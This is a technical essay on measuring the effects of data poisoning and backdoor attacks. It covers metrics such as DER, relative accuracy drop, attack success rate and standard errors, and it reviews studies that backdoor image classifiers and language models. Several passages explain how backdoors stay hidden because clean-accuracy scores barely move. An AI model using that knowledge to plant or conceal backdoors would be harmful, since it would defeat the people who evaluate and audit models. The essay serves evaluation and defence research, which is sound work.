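$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{acc}}) + 1}{2}$$

Here Δ_ASR is the fall in attack success rate and Δ_acc is the fall in accuracy on clean test data, both as fractions. A defence that cuts attack success from 100% to 5% and accuracy from 92% to 90% scores (0.95 − 0.02 + 1)/2, or 0.965. X, Y and Z have no DER because they have no attack success rate.

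The formula gives equal weight to a point of accuracy and a point of attack success, which can produce odd results. Replacing a ten-class model with a program that always gives the same harmless answer would cut attack success from 100% to zero and accuracy from 92% to 10%. The replacement would score 0.59, while leaving the backdoor in place would score 0.50. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) chooses the operating point of its backdoor detector by maximising DER, so a user who cared more about accuracy might want a different setting.

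DER's formula also counts any rise in accuracy as a drop of zero. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) found in *TARE* that this conceals a flaw in BackdoorBench, a standard set of backdoored models. For three of its sixteen attacks, the setting that lowers the learning rate during training never took effect, which left the models less accurate than they should have been. Some defences retrain the model, so they made up for the poor training as well as removing the backdoor. In the published results that Xu and colleagues examined for these defences, DER hid a gain in accuracy in 13 of 15 cases with the badly trained models and in none of 25 with properly trained ones.

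One affected defence is TSBD, from *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024). Its average DER is 97.09%, and average accuracy is 91.34% without the defence and 91.70% with it. The paper takes this as a sign that TSBD removes backdoors with the least loss of accuracy. Xu and colleagues reply that the apparent lack of loss depends on the badly trained models. A reader who sees both accuracies can at least question the unexpected gain, which DER alone does not show.

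### Reporting two numbers instead

The table shows where each score comes from and how it ranks the three invented models.

| Score | Original use | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized Loss of Accuracy | Training data with random wrong labels | Z, X, Y |
| CHAOS score | Altered charts and questions | Z, Y, X |
| Cohen's h | Reworded or mistyped questions | Z, Y, X |
| Rank difference | Images with random noise | Z, Y, X |
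| Effective robustness | New test sets | Depends on the fitted line |
| Defense Effectiveness Rating | Backdoored models | Needs attack success rates |

Only ELA and DER come from experiments with faulty training data. *How Noisy Data Affects Geometric Semantic Genetic Programming* (2017), a study of computer programs that evolve by selection, also presents ELA as a correction to R for noisy training data. The remaining scores come from tests of trained models on altered or unfamiliar inputs. They can still be calculated from C and P, but their success in those tests is weak evidence that they work well for poisoned models.

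Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, argues against combined scores because the trade-off has two dimensions, so any single number hides information. The benchmark covers 186 image classifiers trained to withstand manipulated inputs. For each, it reports the loss in clean accuracy compared with ordinary models separately from the accuracy under attack. For example, the most robust model on one CIFAR-10 test has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under attack. The best ordinary model has 99.5% clean accuracy, so the robust one makes 59 more errors per thousand clean images. Whether the added robustness justifies those errors depends on how often attacks occur.

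The same argument applies to defences against poisoning. On the Actor dataset, CoLAT is worth using only if the probability of an attack exceeds about 27%. It is therefore worth using for someone who puts that probability at 50%, but not for someone who puts it at 10%. A single score can't reflect this difference because it would be the same for both people.

People who have to choose a model can often compare C and P directly, without a combined score. X and Z both beat Y on C and on P, so Y can be ruled out whatever the risk of attack. Only the choice between X and Z requires a judgement, and for that, expected accuracy is a better combined score than any in the table because its weight is the probability of an attack, which a reader can dispute and replace.

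Two numbers may still be too few if an attack mainly affects one class. Khan and Abusaqer also report macro-F1, which averages a score for each class so that rare classes count as much as common ones. When they flipped 20% of the MNIST labels, macro-F1 fell by 7.16 points for logistic regression and accuracy fell by 7.05, so macro-F1 added little information. It would have added much more in the experiment where poisoning made a model misclassify nearly every truck but left its overall accuracy unchanged.

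## Reference models, averages and error bars

The measured drop in accuracy depends on which clean model supplies C, and researchers who test a defence can choose from more than one. Suppose we retrain X with a defence. The defended version reaches 88% accuracy with clean training data and 84% after poisoning, while X falls from 95% to 76%. The defended version's drop is 4.5% relative to its own clean accuracy, but 11.6% relative to X's clean accuracy.

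### Choosing the reference

| Reference | Its accuracy | Relative drop to 84% | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defended model, clean data | 88% | 4.5% | How much harm does the attack do once the defence is in place? |
| X, clean data | 95% | 11.6% | How much do the attack and the defence cost together? |
| X, poisoned data | 76% | −10.5% | How much does the defence help if the attack happens? |

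For a claim that a defence makes training less sensitive to poison, the right reference is the defended model's own clean accuracy. That comparison leaves out the 7 points by which the defence lowers accuracy even without an attack. Those points also matter to a company that now trains X on data it trusts and is considering accepting data from strangers. Its accuracy is 95% today and could fall to 84%, so the relevant figure is the relative drop of 11.6%. For someone who has no choice about the data, the right reference is poisoned X. In that case, the defence lowers accuracy by 7 points without an attack and raises it by 8 with one, so it is worth using if the probability of attack exceeds 7/15, or about 0.47.

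The defence keeps 92.6% of X's clean accuracy and the attack leaves 95.5% of that, so multiplying the two shares shows that 88.4% remains after both. If a paper reports all four accuracies (clean and poisoned, with and without the defence), readers can calculate whichever drop they need.

The choice of reference matters most for defences that lower accuracy on clean data. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared ways for the server in federated learning to combine updates from 1,000 simulated devices. On CIFAR-10 with no attack, plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy, while Krum, a defence that keeps only one of the submitted updates, reached 46.9%. If an attack did no further harm, Krum's relative drop would be zero from its own clean accuracy but 45.8% from that of plain averaging. The two references give the same relative drop for a defence that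 caps the size of each update, because its accuracy without an attack was also 86.6%.

### Attack impact in federated learning

Shejwalkar and colleagues define attack impact as the drop, in percentage points, from the highest accuracy that the shared model reaches in any training round without an attack to the highest it reaches under attack. If accuracy under attack climbed to 80% and then collapsed to 30%, the calculation would use 80%. That makes sense if the operator checks each round's model on clean data and keeps the best one, but it understates the harm to an operator who deploys the last one. Chance also raises the peak more when accuracy swings widely from round to round, so if the attack makes training erratic, the difference between peaks will be somewhat too small.

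The paper's relative drops for FEMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits in 62 classes, depend on which section the figures come from. The introduction gives a clean accuracy of 83.4%, which falls to 81.4% when 0.1% of devices train on poisoned data and to 73.4% when 0.01% of devices send tampered updates. The relative drops are 2.4% and 12.0%. The results section gives a clean accuracy of 82.3% and drops of about 5 points for poisoned data and 2 for tampered updates, or 6.1% and 2.4%. Because the two sections differ even on which attack does more harm, neither set of figures is a safe basis for comparing the attacks. Both sets support the paper's broader conclusion that so few compromised devices don't prevent the model from learning.

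The paper also cites a clean accuracy of 85% on FEMNIST from earlier research. Compared with that figure, a model at 81.4% has lost 3.6 points instead of 2.0. A reference borrowed from another paper can exaggerate the drop because that paper's model may have had better settings or more training.

The operator of a real system may have no reference. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a provider whose model reaches 78% to 82% will never know that 85% was possible, and will assume the lower figure is the best achievable. A company's own task usually has no public benchmark, and in federated learning the company can't inspect the training data because they stay on users' devices.

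Such an operator could train a reference model on a small set of examples it has checked by hand, but that model would be less accurate because it had less data. Suppose that full clean data would give 85%, the checked examples alone give 81%, and the poisoned model scores 80%. The operator would measure a drop of one point, although the attack had caused a drop of five. With a slightly smaller checked set, the reference model would score below the poisoned model, and the attack would appear to have improved accuracy.

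### Averaging over datasets

Researchers who test models on several datasets often want one overall drop for each model. They can calculate the relative drop on every dataset and average the results, or average the accuracies first and calculate a single relative drop. These methods can rank models differently for robustness, as they do for two invented models, S and T.

| | S | T |
|---|---|---|
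| Dataset 1 | 50% to 40% | 50% to 47% |
| Dataset 2 | 100% to 100% | 100% to 88% |
| Relative drops | 20% and 0% | 6% and 12% |
| Mean of the relative drops | 10% | 9% |
| Mean accuracy | 75% to 70% | 75% to 67.5% |
| Relative drop of mean accuracy | 6.7% | 10% |

The mean of the relative drops favours T, and the relative drop of mean accuracy favours S. The second is also an average of the relative drops, but with weights proportional to clean accuracy:

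$$\frac{\sum (C_i - P_i)}{\sum C_i} = \sum w_i R_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{C_i}{\sum C_j}$$

Here i runs over the datasets. Dataset 2, where S lost no accuracy, gets two thirds of the weight because both models were twice as accurate there.

The relative drop of mean accuracy is the better summary if the datasets represent two kinds of tasks that occur equally often, because it measures the share of correct answers that the user loses. The mean of the ratios suits a researcher who treats each dataset as a separate test of sensitivity and sees no reason to give easy datasets more weight.

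Weighting by clean accuracy can reverse the ranking of two models that do well on different datasets. Suppose one model falls from 50% to 45% on the first dataset and from 90% to 54% on the second, while another falls from 90% to 80% and from 50% to 29%. The first model has the smaller relative drop on both datasets, at 10% against 11% and 40% against 42%. But its relative drop in mean accuracy is larger, at 29% against 22%, because the attack does more damage on the dataset where its clean accuracy is higher. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the pooled data.

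With a geometric mean, averaging the accuracies before dividing gives the same relative drop as dividing first. For S, the shares of accuracy kept are 0.80 and 1.00, and the square root of their product is 0.894, an average drop of 10.6%. For T, the average drop is 9.0%. However, a single accuracy of zero after poisoning makes the overall drop 100%, whatever the results on the other datasets.

Averaging over datasets can also hide differences between models. With 20% of labels flipped, Khan and Abusaqer's logistic regression lost a larger share of its accuracy than the support vector machine did on MNIST, but a smaller share on Fashion-MNIST. Averaged over both datasets, each model's relative drop is 6.9%.

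### Dividing by another model's errors

Some benchmarks divide a model's errors by those of a reference model instead of using the model's own clean accuracy. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tests models that answer questions about images, using 133 settings of blur, noise, rotation and other distortions. One of its scores divides a model's error rate under each type of distortion by that of the model with the lowest clean accuracy, then averages the ratios over the types.

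The choice of reference model can change the ranking, because dividing by its error rates gives more weight to the types of distortion it handles well. Suppose that under two attacks, one model gets 10% and 40% of test inputs wrong and another gets 20% and 28% wrong. If the reference model's error rates are 20% and 80%, the averages are 0.50 and 0.68, and the first model ranks higher. If they are 80% and 40%, the averages are 0.56 and 0.48, and the second ranks higher.

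Saxena and colleagues also divide each point drop by the accuracy that a model gains from seeing the image. This resembles the correction for guessing, but they measure the floor by removing the images. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with ten options each, the model InternVL3.5-8B answered 41.0% correctly with images and 26.8% without, well above the 10% expected from guessing. It ranks third best of nine models by errors relative to the reference model, but second worst by the share of its gain from images that the distortions removed.

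### Averages and worst cases

An average over poisoning rates depends on which rates the experimenter tested. On MNIST, the average relative drop over 5%, 10% and 20% poisoning is 5.0% for logistic regression and 4.5% for the support vector machine, so the support vector machine looks more robust. Without the 20% rate, the averages are 3.6% and 3.8%, and logistic regression looks more robust. A plain average treats every tested rate as equally likely, though experimenters don't usually choose rates with that in mind.

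The worst case avoids that assumption, but it usually just repeats the result at the highest poisoning rate tested. The support vector machine on Fashion-MNIST was an exception, with its worst relative drop of 8.6% at 10% poisoning, compared with 7.8% at 20%.

Taking the worst case makes more sense across attacks than across poisoning rates. An attacker who controls 5% of the data can't choose to control 20%, but can pick whichever attack works best with 5%. For accidental damage, such as careless labelling, an average weighted by how often each kind of error occurs is more informative.

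In *VLM-RobustBench*, which model is most fragile depends on whether fragility is measured by the largest drop or by how often large drops occur. On MMBench, a set of questions that depend heavily on the image, Molmo2-8B had the largest single drop of the nine models, 33.9 points, but it lost more than a tenth of its clean accuracy in only 4.5% of the settings. InternVL3.5-4B had a smaller maximum drop, 30.5 points, but it lost more than a tenth of its clean accuracy in 9.8% of the settings, the highest rate of the nine.

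Saxena and colleagues call a drop severe if it exceeds 10% of clean accuracy. They also sort drops by points, from "benign" (at most 1 point) to "catastrophic" (more than 10). By these definitions, X's drop is both severe and catastrophic. Y's drop is neither, but it is exactly 10% of clean accuracy, so it would become severe if Y got one more test input wrong.

The two scales give different results when clean accuracy is low. Gemma-3-12B answered 33.0% of the MMMU-Pro questions correctly without distortion, so any loss above 3.3 points counted as severe. It had severe drops in 36 of the 133 settings and catastrophic drops in none. On MMBench, where it started at 85.3%, it had severe drops in 11 settings and catastrophic drops in 9. A threshold in points would make Gemma look safe on the harder questions, even though it lost 30% of its correct answers in its worst result there.

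### The standard error of a drop

Every drop is estimated from a limited number of test inputs, and another sample of inputs would give a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how much the estimate typically varies from sample to sample. As a rule of thumb, the true value lies within two standard errors of the estimate in 95% of samples.

When the clean and poisoned models face the same test set, the precision depends on how many answers changed. Let L be the number of inputs that went from right to wrong, G the number that went from wrong to right, and n the size of the test set. The point drop, as a fraction, is (L − G)/n, and its standard error is

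$$\text{SE}(C - P) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{L + G - \frac{(L - G)^2}{n}}$$

This follows from a formula that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends for comparing two language models on the same questions. Each input contributes 1, −1 or 0 to the difference, and inputs on which the two models agree add no uncertainty of their own. In the earlier example, X lost 220 correct answers out of 1,000 inputs and gained 30. The standard error of its 19-point drop is therefore 1.5 points, so the drop is accurate to within about 3 points.

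Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate test sets gives nearly the same standard error for X, but it can greatly overestimate the error when few answers change. Mild distortions in *VLM-RobustBench* turned an average of 1.79% of the 869 MMBench answers from right to wrong and 1.05% from wrong to right. For a model with those rates, the drop is 0.74 points, with a standard error of 0.57. Treating the test sets as separate would give a standard error of about 1.6. Even a standard error of 0.57 is too large to reliably distinguish a "benign" drop of 0.7 points from a "mild" one of 1.5.

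The relative drop has its own error because C is also an estimate. Let K be the number of inputs that both models got right. Then, approximately,

$$\text{SE}(R) \approx \frac{1}{nC}\sqrt{K R^2 + L(1 - R)^2 + G}$$

For X, K is 730 and the standard error of R is 1.5 percentage points, so the 95% range for its relative drop is about 17% to 23%. Dividing the standard error of the point drop by C gives almost the same standard error and is accurate enough for most purposes. Neither approximation works well when C is so low that chance could change it by a large fraction. In that case, it is safer to repeatedly resample the test set with replacement and recalculate R each time.

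These formulas assume that test inputs are independent. They often aren't, for example when a test set contains many digits by the same writer or many frames from one video. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on a reading test in which many questions shared a passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

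### How firm is the MNIST reversal?

On MNIST with 20% of labels flipped, logistic regression was more accurate than the support vector machine but had the larger relative drop. Khan and Abusaqer used 2,000 test images and report accuracies, but not how many images changed from correct to incorrect and how many changed the other way, so their figures give only a range of possible errors.

Logistic regression got 79 more test images right, a lead of 3.95 points in accuracy. This lead is unlikely to be due to the choice of test images, because its standard error is at most 1.4 points, which it would reach if the two models never got the same image wrong.

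The difference in relative drop, 7.8% against 5.9%, is less certain. In the most favourable case, flipping labels turned some right answers wrong but no wrong answers right. If the changes in the two models were also independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.9 percentage points, a little under half the gap of 1.9. If each model's errors before and after poisoning were unrelated, the standard error would be about 1.8 points, and the gap could easily be chance. The true standard error is probably between these values. Publishing each model's answer to every image would let readers calculate it without training any more models.

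With 10% of labels flipped, the relative drops differ by 0.4 percentage points, less than the standard error of about 0.7 points even in the favourable case.

More comparisons also mean more false alarms. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that K models form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 15 pairs for six models. If none of the six really differed and the 15 tests were independent, there would be a 54% chance that at least one test would look significant at the usual 5% level. A researcher who searches a large table for reversals should therefore expect to find some by chance.

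### Variation between training runs

All these errors come from the choice of test images, with the trained models held fixed. Khan and Abusaqer used only one random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, so they flipped only one set of labels at each rate. With another seed, they might have flipped the labels of more of the images that affect the support vector machine. We can't estimate that variation from a single run.

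Neural networks trained on the same data can differ in accuracy, because training starts from random weights and shows the examples in random order. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 500 seeds and found that accuracies near 90.5% were as common as accuracies near 91.0%. A drop of half a percentage point on such a network could therefore occur without any poison.

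Researchers disagree about what this variation means. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) finds pairs of CIFAR-10 runs that differ by more than a point in accuracy. It tests whether a seed that does well on one half of the test set also does well on the other, and concludes that the networks hardly differ in real quality. On this view, the seed mainly changes which borderline images a network gets right, and a larger test set would shrink the gap.

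*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a different pattern for a language model trained further on new text. The usual margin of error for a 1,000-question test was 3.4 points either way, and variation between runs was about twice as large. Further training of a large model may be less stable than training a small image network until it stops improving. A researcher studying poisoning can't assume either pattern and has to repeat the runs to find out which applies.

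The clean run needs repeating as well as the poisoned runs. If a single clean run scores half a point too high by chance, every drop measured from it is half a point too large, at every poisoning rate. The drops are then consistent with one another and look more reliable than they are.

If accuracies vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a drop calculated from one clean and one poisoned run has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and the difference between two models' drops has a standard deviation of 1.0 point. Averaging over five clean and five poisoned runs per model lowers the standard deviation of that difference to about 0.45 points. Training both models on the same poisoned datasets can lower it further, because an unusually harmful draw of labels is then likely to affect both.

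### Repeated splits and tuning

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) shows how much such choices can matter. Ngo, Alom and colleagues ran more than 453,000 experiments on seven attacks and a range of defences. They randomly split each dataset into training, validation and test sets five times. For each split, they chose the network's settings by its accuracy on clean validation data, then ran the test three times.

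Each test used 50 target items that the network had classified correctly. For each target, the attacker changed one to five links to make the network misclassify it, and the researchers then retrained the network and checked its prediction. Since every target starts out correct, C is 100% on the targets, and the misclassification rate equals both the point drop and the relative drop. This rate may slightly overstate the harm from poisoning, because a network retrained on clean links would also misclassify some borderline targets. Retraining without an attack would measure how often this happens.

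For one type of network under an attack called SGA, tuning changed the misclassification rate by an average of 15.27% compared with the fixed settings common in earlier papers. Tuned networks were generally more vulnerable on the citation datasets Cora and Citeseer, but some were more robust on Pubmed. A paper that skips tuning can therefore make an attack look stronger or weaker than it would be against a tuned network.

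The repeated splits show that many differences between attacks are too small to matter. With one link changed on Cora, the three strongest poisoning attacks made an undefended network misclassify 33.5%, 33.3% and 32.8% of the targets. The table gives their standard deviations as 0.04 to 0.07. These must be fractions, equal to 4 to 7 points, because rates based on 50 items can hardly vary less. Averaging 15 runs leaves a standard error of at least 1 to 2 points, so the order of the three attacks is undecided. On Squirrel, a network of web pages, a simple baseline attack averaged 34.7% with a standard deviation of 27.4 points, so a paper using a single split could have reported almost any degree of success.

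The choice of dataset and targets also matters. Nettack, a well-known attack, had the best average rank on datasets where linked items usually belong to the same class, and the second worst where they usually don't. Earlier studies mostly chose targets by how confident the network was about them, which left out many highly linked items. Ngo and colleagues included such items and found them much harder to attack.

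Like any drop from a model's own clean results, their measure still doesn't reflect how accurate the model was before the attack. On the Chameleon dataset, the defence GNNGuard removed every link from the graph, and no attack caused any errors on the targets, which is perfect robustness by misclassification rate. But the researchers picked the targets from items that the defended network already classified correctly, so the zero error rates don't measure how much accuracy it lost by discarding the links.

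## Backdoors and other targeted attacks

Absolute accuracy and relative drop are both calculated from ordinary test inputs, so they barely change when an attack affects only inputs the attacker chooses. Suppose a backdoor lowers model Z's accuracy from 85% to 84.7%. By both measures, Z looks more robust than it did when an attack lowered its accuracy by 5 points, but anyone who knows the trigger can now make it give a wrong answer.

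The attacker wants the drop in accuracy on ordinary inputs to be small, since a large one might prompt the model's owner to investigate. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* therefore treats a backdoored model's accuracy on these inputs as a measure of the attack's stealth. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025), a study of models that write summaries of program code, tracks the quality of ordinary summaries for the same reason, and discusses it only where it falls noticeably (by more than 5%) compared with the clean model. A low R is a good sign about the model after label flipping, but after a backdoor attack it may only mean that the attack is well hidden.

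### Attack success rate

For a backdoor that steers inputs towards one target class, the usual measure is

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs from other classes that the model puts in the target class}}{\text{all triggered inputs from other classes}}$$

Khan and Abusaqer calculate the attack success rate using only test images from outside the target class. Fashion-MNIST's ten classes are equally common, so the denominator is 1,800 of the 2,000 test images. Including the other 200, which already belong in the target class, would inflate the result. If the backdoor worked on half of the 1,800 and the model classified all 200 others correctly, the rate would be 55% instead of 50%.

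Other papers measure attack success differently. Suppose a backdoored model correctly classifies 1,440 of 1,800 images without the trigger. The trigger sends 1,400 of those 1,440 to the target class, along with 300 that the model was already getting wrong, and changes nothing else. The formula above gives a success rate of 1,700/1,800, or 94%. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) counts only inputs that the backdoored model classifies correctly without the trigger, which gives 1,400/1,440, or 97%. Panaitescu-Liess, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, use the percentage of test samples that the model gets right without the trigger and wrong with it, which gives 1,400/1,800, or 78%. This percentage can't exceed the model's ordinary accuracy, so the same backdoor would look weaker in a less accurate model.

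A clean model also sometimes predicts the attacker's target class by mistake. Khan and Abusaqer's clean support vector machine misclassified about 23% of the Fashion-MNIST images. If it spread those errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would assign around 2.6% of the images from other classes to the target class without any backdoor. That rate is negligible compared with an attack success rate of 99%, but would be significant if the success rate were 5%.

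A high success rate doesn't show that the backdoor is precise, because a model that gave the attacker's answer to everything would score 100%. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* adds a false trigger rate, the share of clean inputs that set off the backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) also tested phrases that resembled the trigger. Their backdoor made a language model switch from English to German, and their "clean accuracy" is the share of outputs that stayed in the original language when the trigger was absent. This measure is neither C nor P, and it doesn't measure the quality of the outputs.

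### Three backdoored image classifiers

Khan and Abusaqer tested backdoors at the same poisoning rates as label flipping (5%, 10% and 20%) on the same three classifiers and two datasets. The attack success rate was between 96.7% and 100% in all 18 conditions. The table shows the results with 20% of the training images poisoned.

| Dataset | Model | C | P | R | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
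| MNIST | Logistic regression | 90.05% | 89.80% | 0.3% | 98.8% |
| MNIST | Support vector machine | 84.00% | 82.85% | 1.4% | 99.6% |
| MNIST | Random forest | 94.75% | 94.25% | 0.5% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 82.95% | 82.00% | 1.1% | 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Support vector machine | 76.65% | 73.35% | 4.3% | 99.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 84.55% | 84.45% | 0.1% | 100% |

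The support vector machine's losses of 1.15 and 3.3 points are the largest on the two datasets at any poisoning rate. Even the 3.3-point loss would be below a 5% alarm threshold. Accuracy rose in three of the 18 conditions, by one to three images out of 2,000.

The random forest, which withstood label flipping best by both measures, also had the highest P in every backdoor condition. But the backdoor attack's success rate against it was 100% in five of the six conditions and 99.2% in the other. The attack's success rate was always lowest against logistic regression, but even there it was at least 96.7%.

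The size of the accuracy drop doesn't show how well the backdoor works. On Fashion-MNIST, the support vector machine lost 0.5 points of accuracy at a 5% poisoning rate and 3.3 points at 20%, while the backdoor's success rate was about the same (99.3% and 99.4%). These are single runs with a simple, visible trigger, so other backdoors may succeed less often.

### Language models and attacks without a trigger

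Some attacks on language models need no trigger. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) studied poisoning that affects only one kind of task. For example, a poisoned model asked for a poem includes a name, place, animal or year that the attacker chose. They fine-tuned, or further trained, 12 finished models on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones. Their success rate is the share of outputs on the targeted task that contain the planted content.

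For poems, the success rate averaged 38.8% over all the models and 16 versions of the attack, but 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70% in their most vulnerable configurations, and the highest rate was 91.5%. The planted content appeared in only 0.47% of outputs on other tasks.

Sun and colleagues also tested the original and poisoned models on three standard benchmarks: MMLU (academic and professional knowledge), HellaSwag (common sense) and ARC-Challenge (school science). Over the 36 pairs of model and benchmark, the mean absolute change was 1.0 point. The largest change, 3.4 points, was a gain. Sun and colleagues count 16 pairs in which the poisoned model scored slightly higher, although their table shows 17. The mean signed change was a gain of about 0.1 points, so measured by point drop, the poisoned models did slightly better than the originals.

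The models tested on the benchmarks were attacked with one of the stronger versions, which planted a particular year and succeeded 64.5% of the time on average. The 1.0-point change should be compared with this rate rather than with 38.8%, which includes many weaker versions.

Changes in benchmark scores were a poor guide to which models the attack had compromised most. Mistral-7B's scores changed most, by 2.0 points on average, but it had the lowest average attack success rate, 25.9%. The main experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Sun and colleagues also retrained three of the models by updating all of their weights. The average success rate was 4.7% with full training and 43.1% with LoRA. Benchmark scores stayed within 2.4 points of the original models' either way, so nobody could have used them to tell which models were safe.

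These comparisons use the model before any fine-tuning as the reference, so the changes include the effect of the 1,000 ordinary examples as well as the 10 poisoned ones. A model fine-tuned on the ordinary examples alone would have been a better reference. Souly and colleagues made that comparison for a backdoor that got a model to comply with harmful requests, and found that the poisoned and unpoisoned versions performed similarly on standard benchmarks.

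Their main result also affects how to compare models. In models of four sizes trained from scratch, 250 poisoned documents were enough for a backdoor that produced gibberish, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. If success depends on the number of poisoned documents, testing two models at the same poisoning rate is a harder test for the one with more training data. The opposite was true for the two older attacks that Lu and colleagues tested.

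### Drops within a targeted group

The relative drop becomes useful again when researchers calculate it on the inputs that the attacker was aiming at. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, introduced attacks on a whole group of similar inputs, such as people of a certain age and education. They measure the rise in errors inside the group, which they call target damage, and outside it, which they call collateral damage. If the group makes up a share s of the test set, the overall point drop is a weighted sum of the two:

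$$C - P = s\,(C_g - P_g) + (1 - s)\,(C_o - P_o)$$

Here g stands for the group and o for all other inputs.

Suppose the group makes up 200 of the 10,000 inputs in a test set, or 2%. The attack cuts the model's accuracy on the group from 90% (180 inputs) to 45% (90 inputs). If nothing changes outside the group, overall accuracy falls by 90 in 10,000, or 0.9 percentage points. If the model started at 90% overall, R is 1% on the full test set and 50% within the group.

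Jagielski and colleagues used 126 poisoned examples on CIFAR-10 to raise the error rate in one group of images to 74%, while accuracy on other images stayed close to the clean model's.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues define the success rate of a group attack as the relative drop in the targeted group's accuracy. Dividing by the group's clean accuracy makes sense because clean accuracy often differs widely between groups. Guessing usually limits the relative drop by keeping accuracy near chance, but this limit matters less here because the model can learn a specific wrong answer for the group and end up far below chance. The success rate is negative if the group's accuracy rises after poisoning.

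In their own experiment, the researchers attacked a classifier of water birds and land birds, trained with a method that gives extra weight to examples an earlier model got wrong. The method is meant to help rare groups, but it also gave extra weight to the poison. The relative drop in the targeted group was 31.4%, compared with 0.8% when they kept the poison from getting the extra weight. Overall accuracy was 66.0% in the first case and 90.8% in the second, so P would have revealed the harm even without the group figure.

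Their test of a defence called EPIc is a better example of hidden harm. EPIc deletes training examples that look like outliers, which can include genuine examples from rare groups. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, it held a backdoor's success rate to 0.1%, with overall accuracy at 94.0%. But accuracy in the worst-served group was 40.5%, compared with 54.8% when the researchers stopped EPIc from deleting rare examples. That is a relative drop of 26%, which doesn't show up in either overall accuracy or the attack success rate.

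In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) measured how many points of accuracy targeted groups of different sizes lost to poisoning. In census data on adults, a group making up 3% of the training set could lose up to 80 points, which would lower overall accuracy by about 2.4 points if the group made up the same share of the test set. The smallest groups in the online comment and photograph datasets were hard to poison, losing an average of 4 and 9 points respectively.

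Larger models generally lost more accuracy. In one group of 314 comments, a very small language model lost 2 points and a larger one lost 82. At the same attack strength, the largest of the four language models had lower accuracy than the smallest in 21 of 32 groups, so in most groups the larger model's bigger loss wasn't just the result of higher starting accuracy.

Group figures are noisy, however. In the example with 200 test inputs, the standard error of the 45-point drop is about 3.5 points, assuming that no wrong answers became right. Jagielski and colleagues report damage for the worst group, the worst five and the worst ten, and in the census data they kept groups of 10 to 100 people. When they doubled the amount of poison, damage in the worst group rose from 31 points to 47, and when they doubled it again, damage fell to 25. In a group of ten, one changed prediction can move accuracy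 by 10 points, and picking the worst of many such groups tends to select groups where chance added to the damage.

### Hard and easy targets

The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so an attack on a single test image can change accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. Researchers therefore repeat such attacks on many randomly chosen images and report the average success rate. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025, revised September 2026) argues that this average is misleading.

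The paper tried to get each of 100 plane images classified as each of the nine other classes, with eight training runs per attack. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the 900 attacks worked every time and 17.44% worked less than 40% of the time, so the average describes few of them well.

To find the hard targets in advance, the paper trained 100 clean models and recorded how often each image was classified correctly throughout training. The average attack success rate was 47.28% for the 50 plane images that the models classified correctly most consistently and 93.83% for the 50 they classified correctly least often. A finished model's confidence was no substitute for this measure. In one comparison, the model was over 99.8% confident on average in both groups of images, but attacks succeeded 47% of the time in one group and 91% in the other.

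Some of the easy successes may not be due to the poison. For a later analysis, the paper excluded 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and target class because the clean model already assigned the image to the target class. A fair success rate requires checking the clean model's predictions for attacks on single images as well as for backdoors.

The paper recommends reporting success on the hardest targets, on the grounds that security should be judged by the worst case. This makes sense for assessing how powerful an attack is. For a model's owner, however, the worst case is an easy target, since an attacker who is free to choose will pick one, and the paper advises defenders to protect those images first. Reporting success on both the hardest and the easiest targets would serve both readers.

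Sorting targets by difficulty this way doesn't always work. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, one attack succeeded 65.6% of the time on the supposedly hardest images and 25.0% on the easiest. The paper attributes this to undertrained models, since each class has only 500 training images. The gap between hard and easy targets also depends on the amount of poison. For pictures of dogs, poisoning 1% of the training data gave success rates of 96% on hard targets and 99% on easy ones, while poisoning 0.1% gave 26% on hard targets and 66% on easy ones.

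### Deferred poisoning

An attacker can also make a model fragile without lowering its accuracy on clean data. *Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack intended to produce a model that does well on clean test images but fails when noise or deliberate manipulation later disturbs its inputs.

On TinyImageNet, the attack largely achieved this. Accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point on three networks, and a ResNet-18 scored 72% with or without poisoning. The smallest manipulation that could fool the ResNet-18 shrank from 0.28% to 0.09% of the size of the image signal by one test, but only from 0.50% to 0.42% by another.

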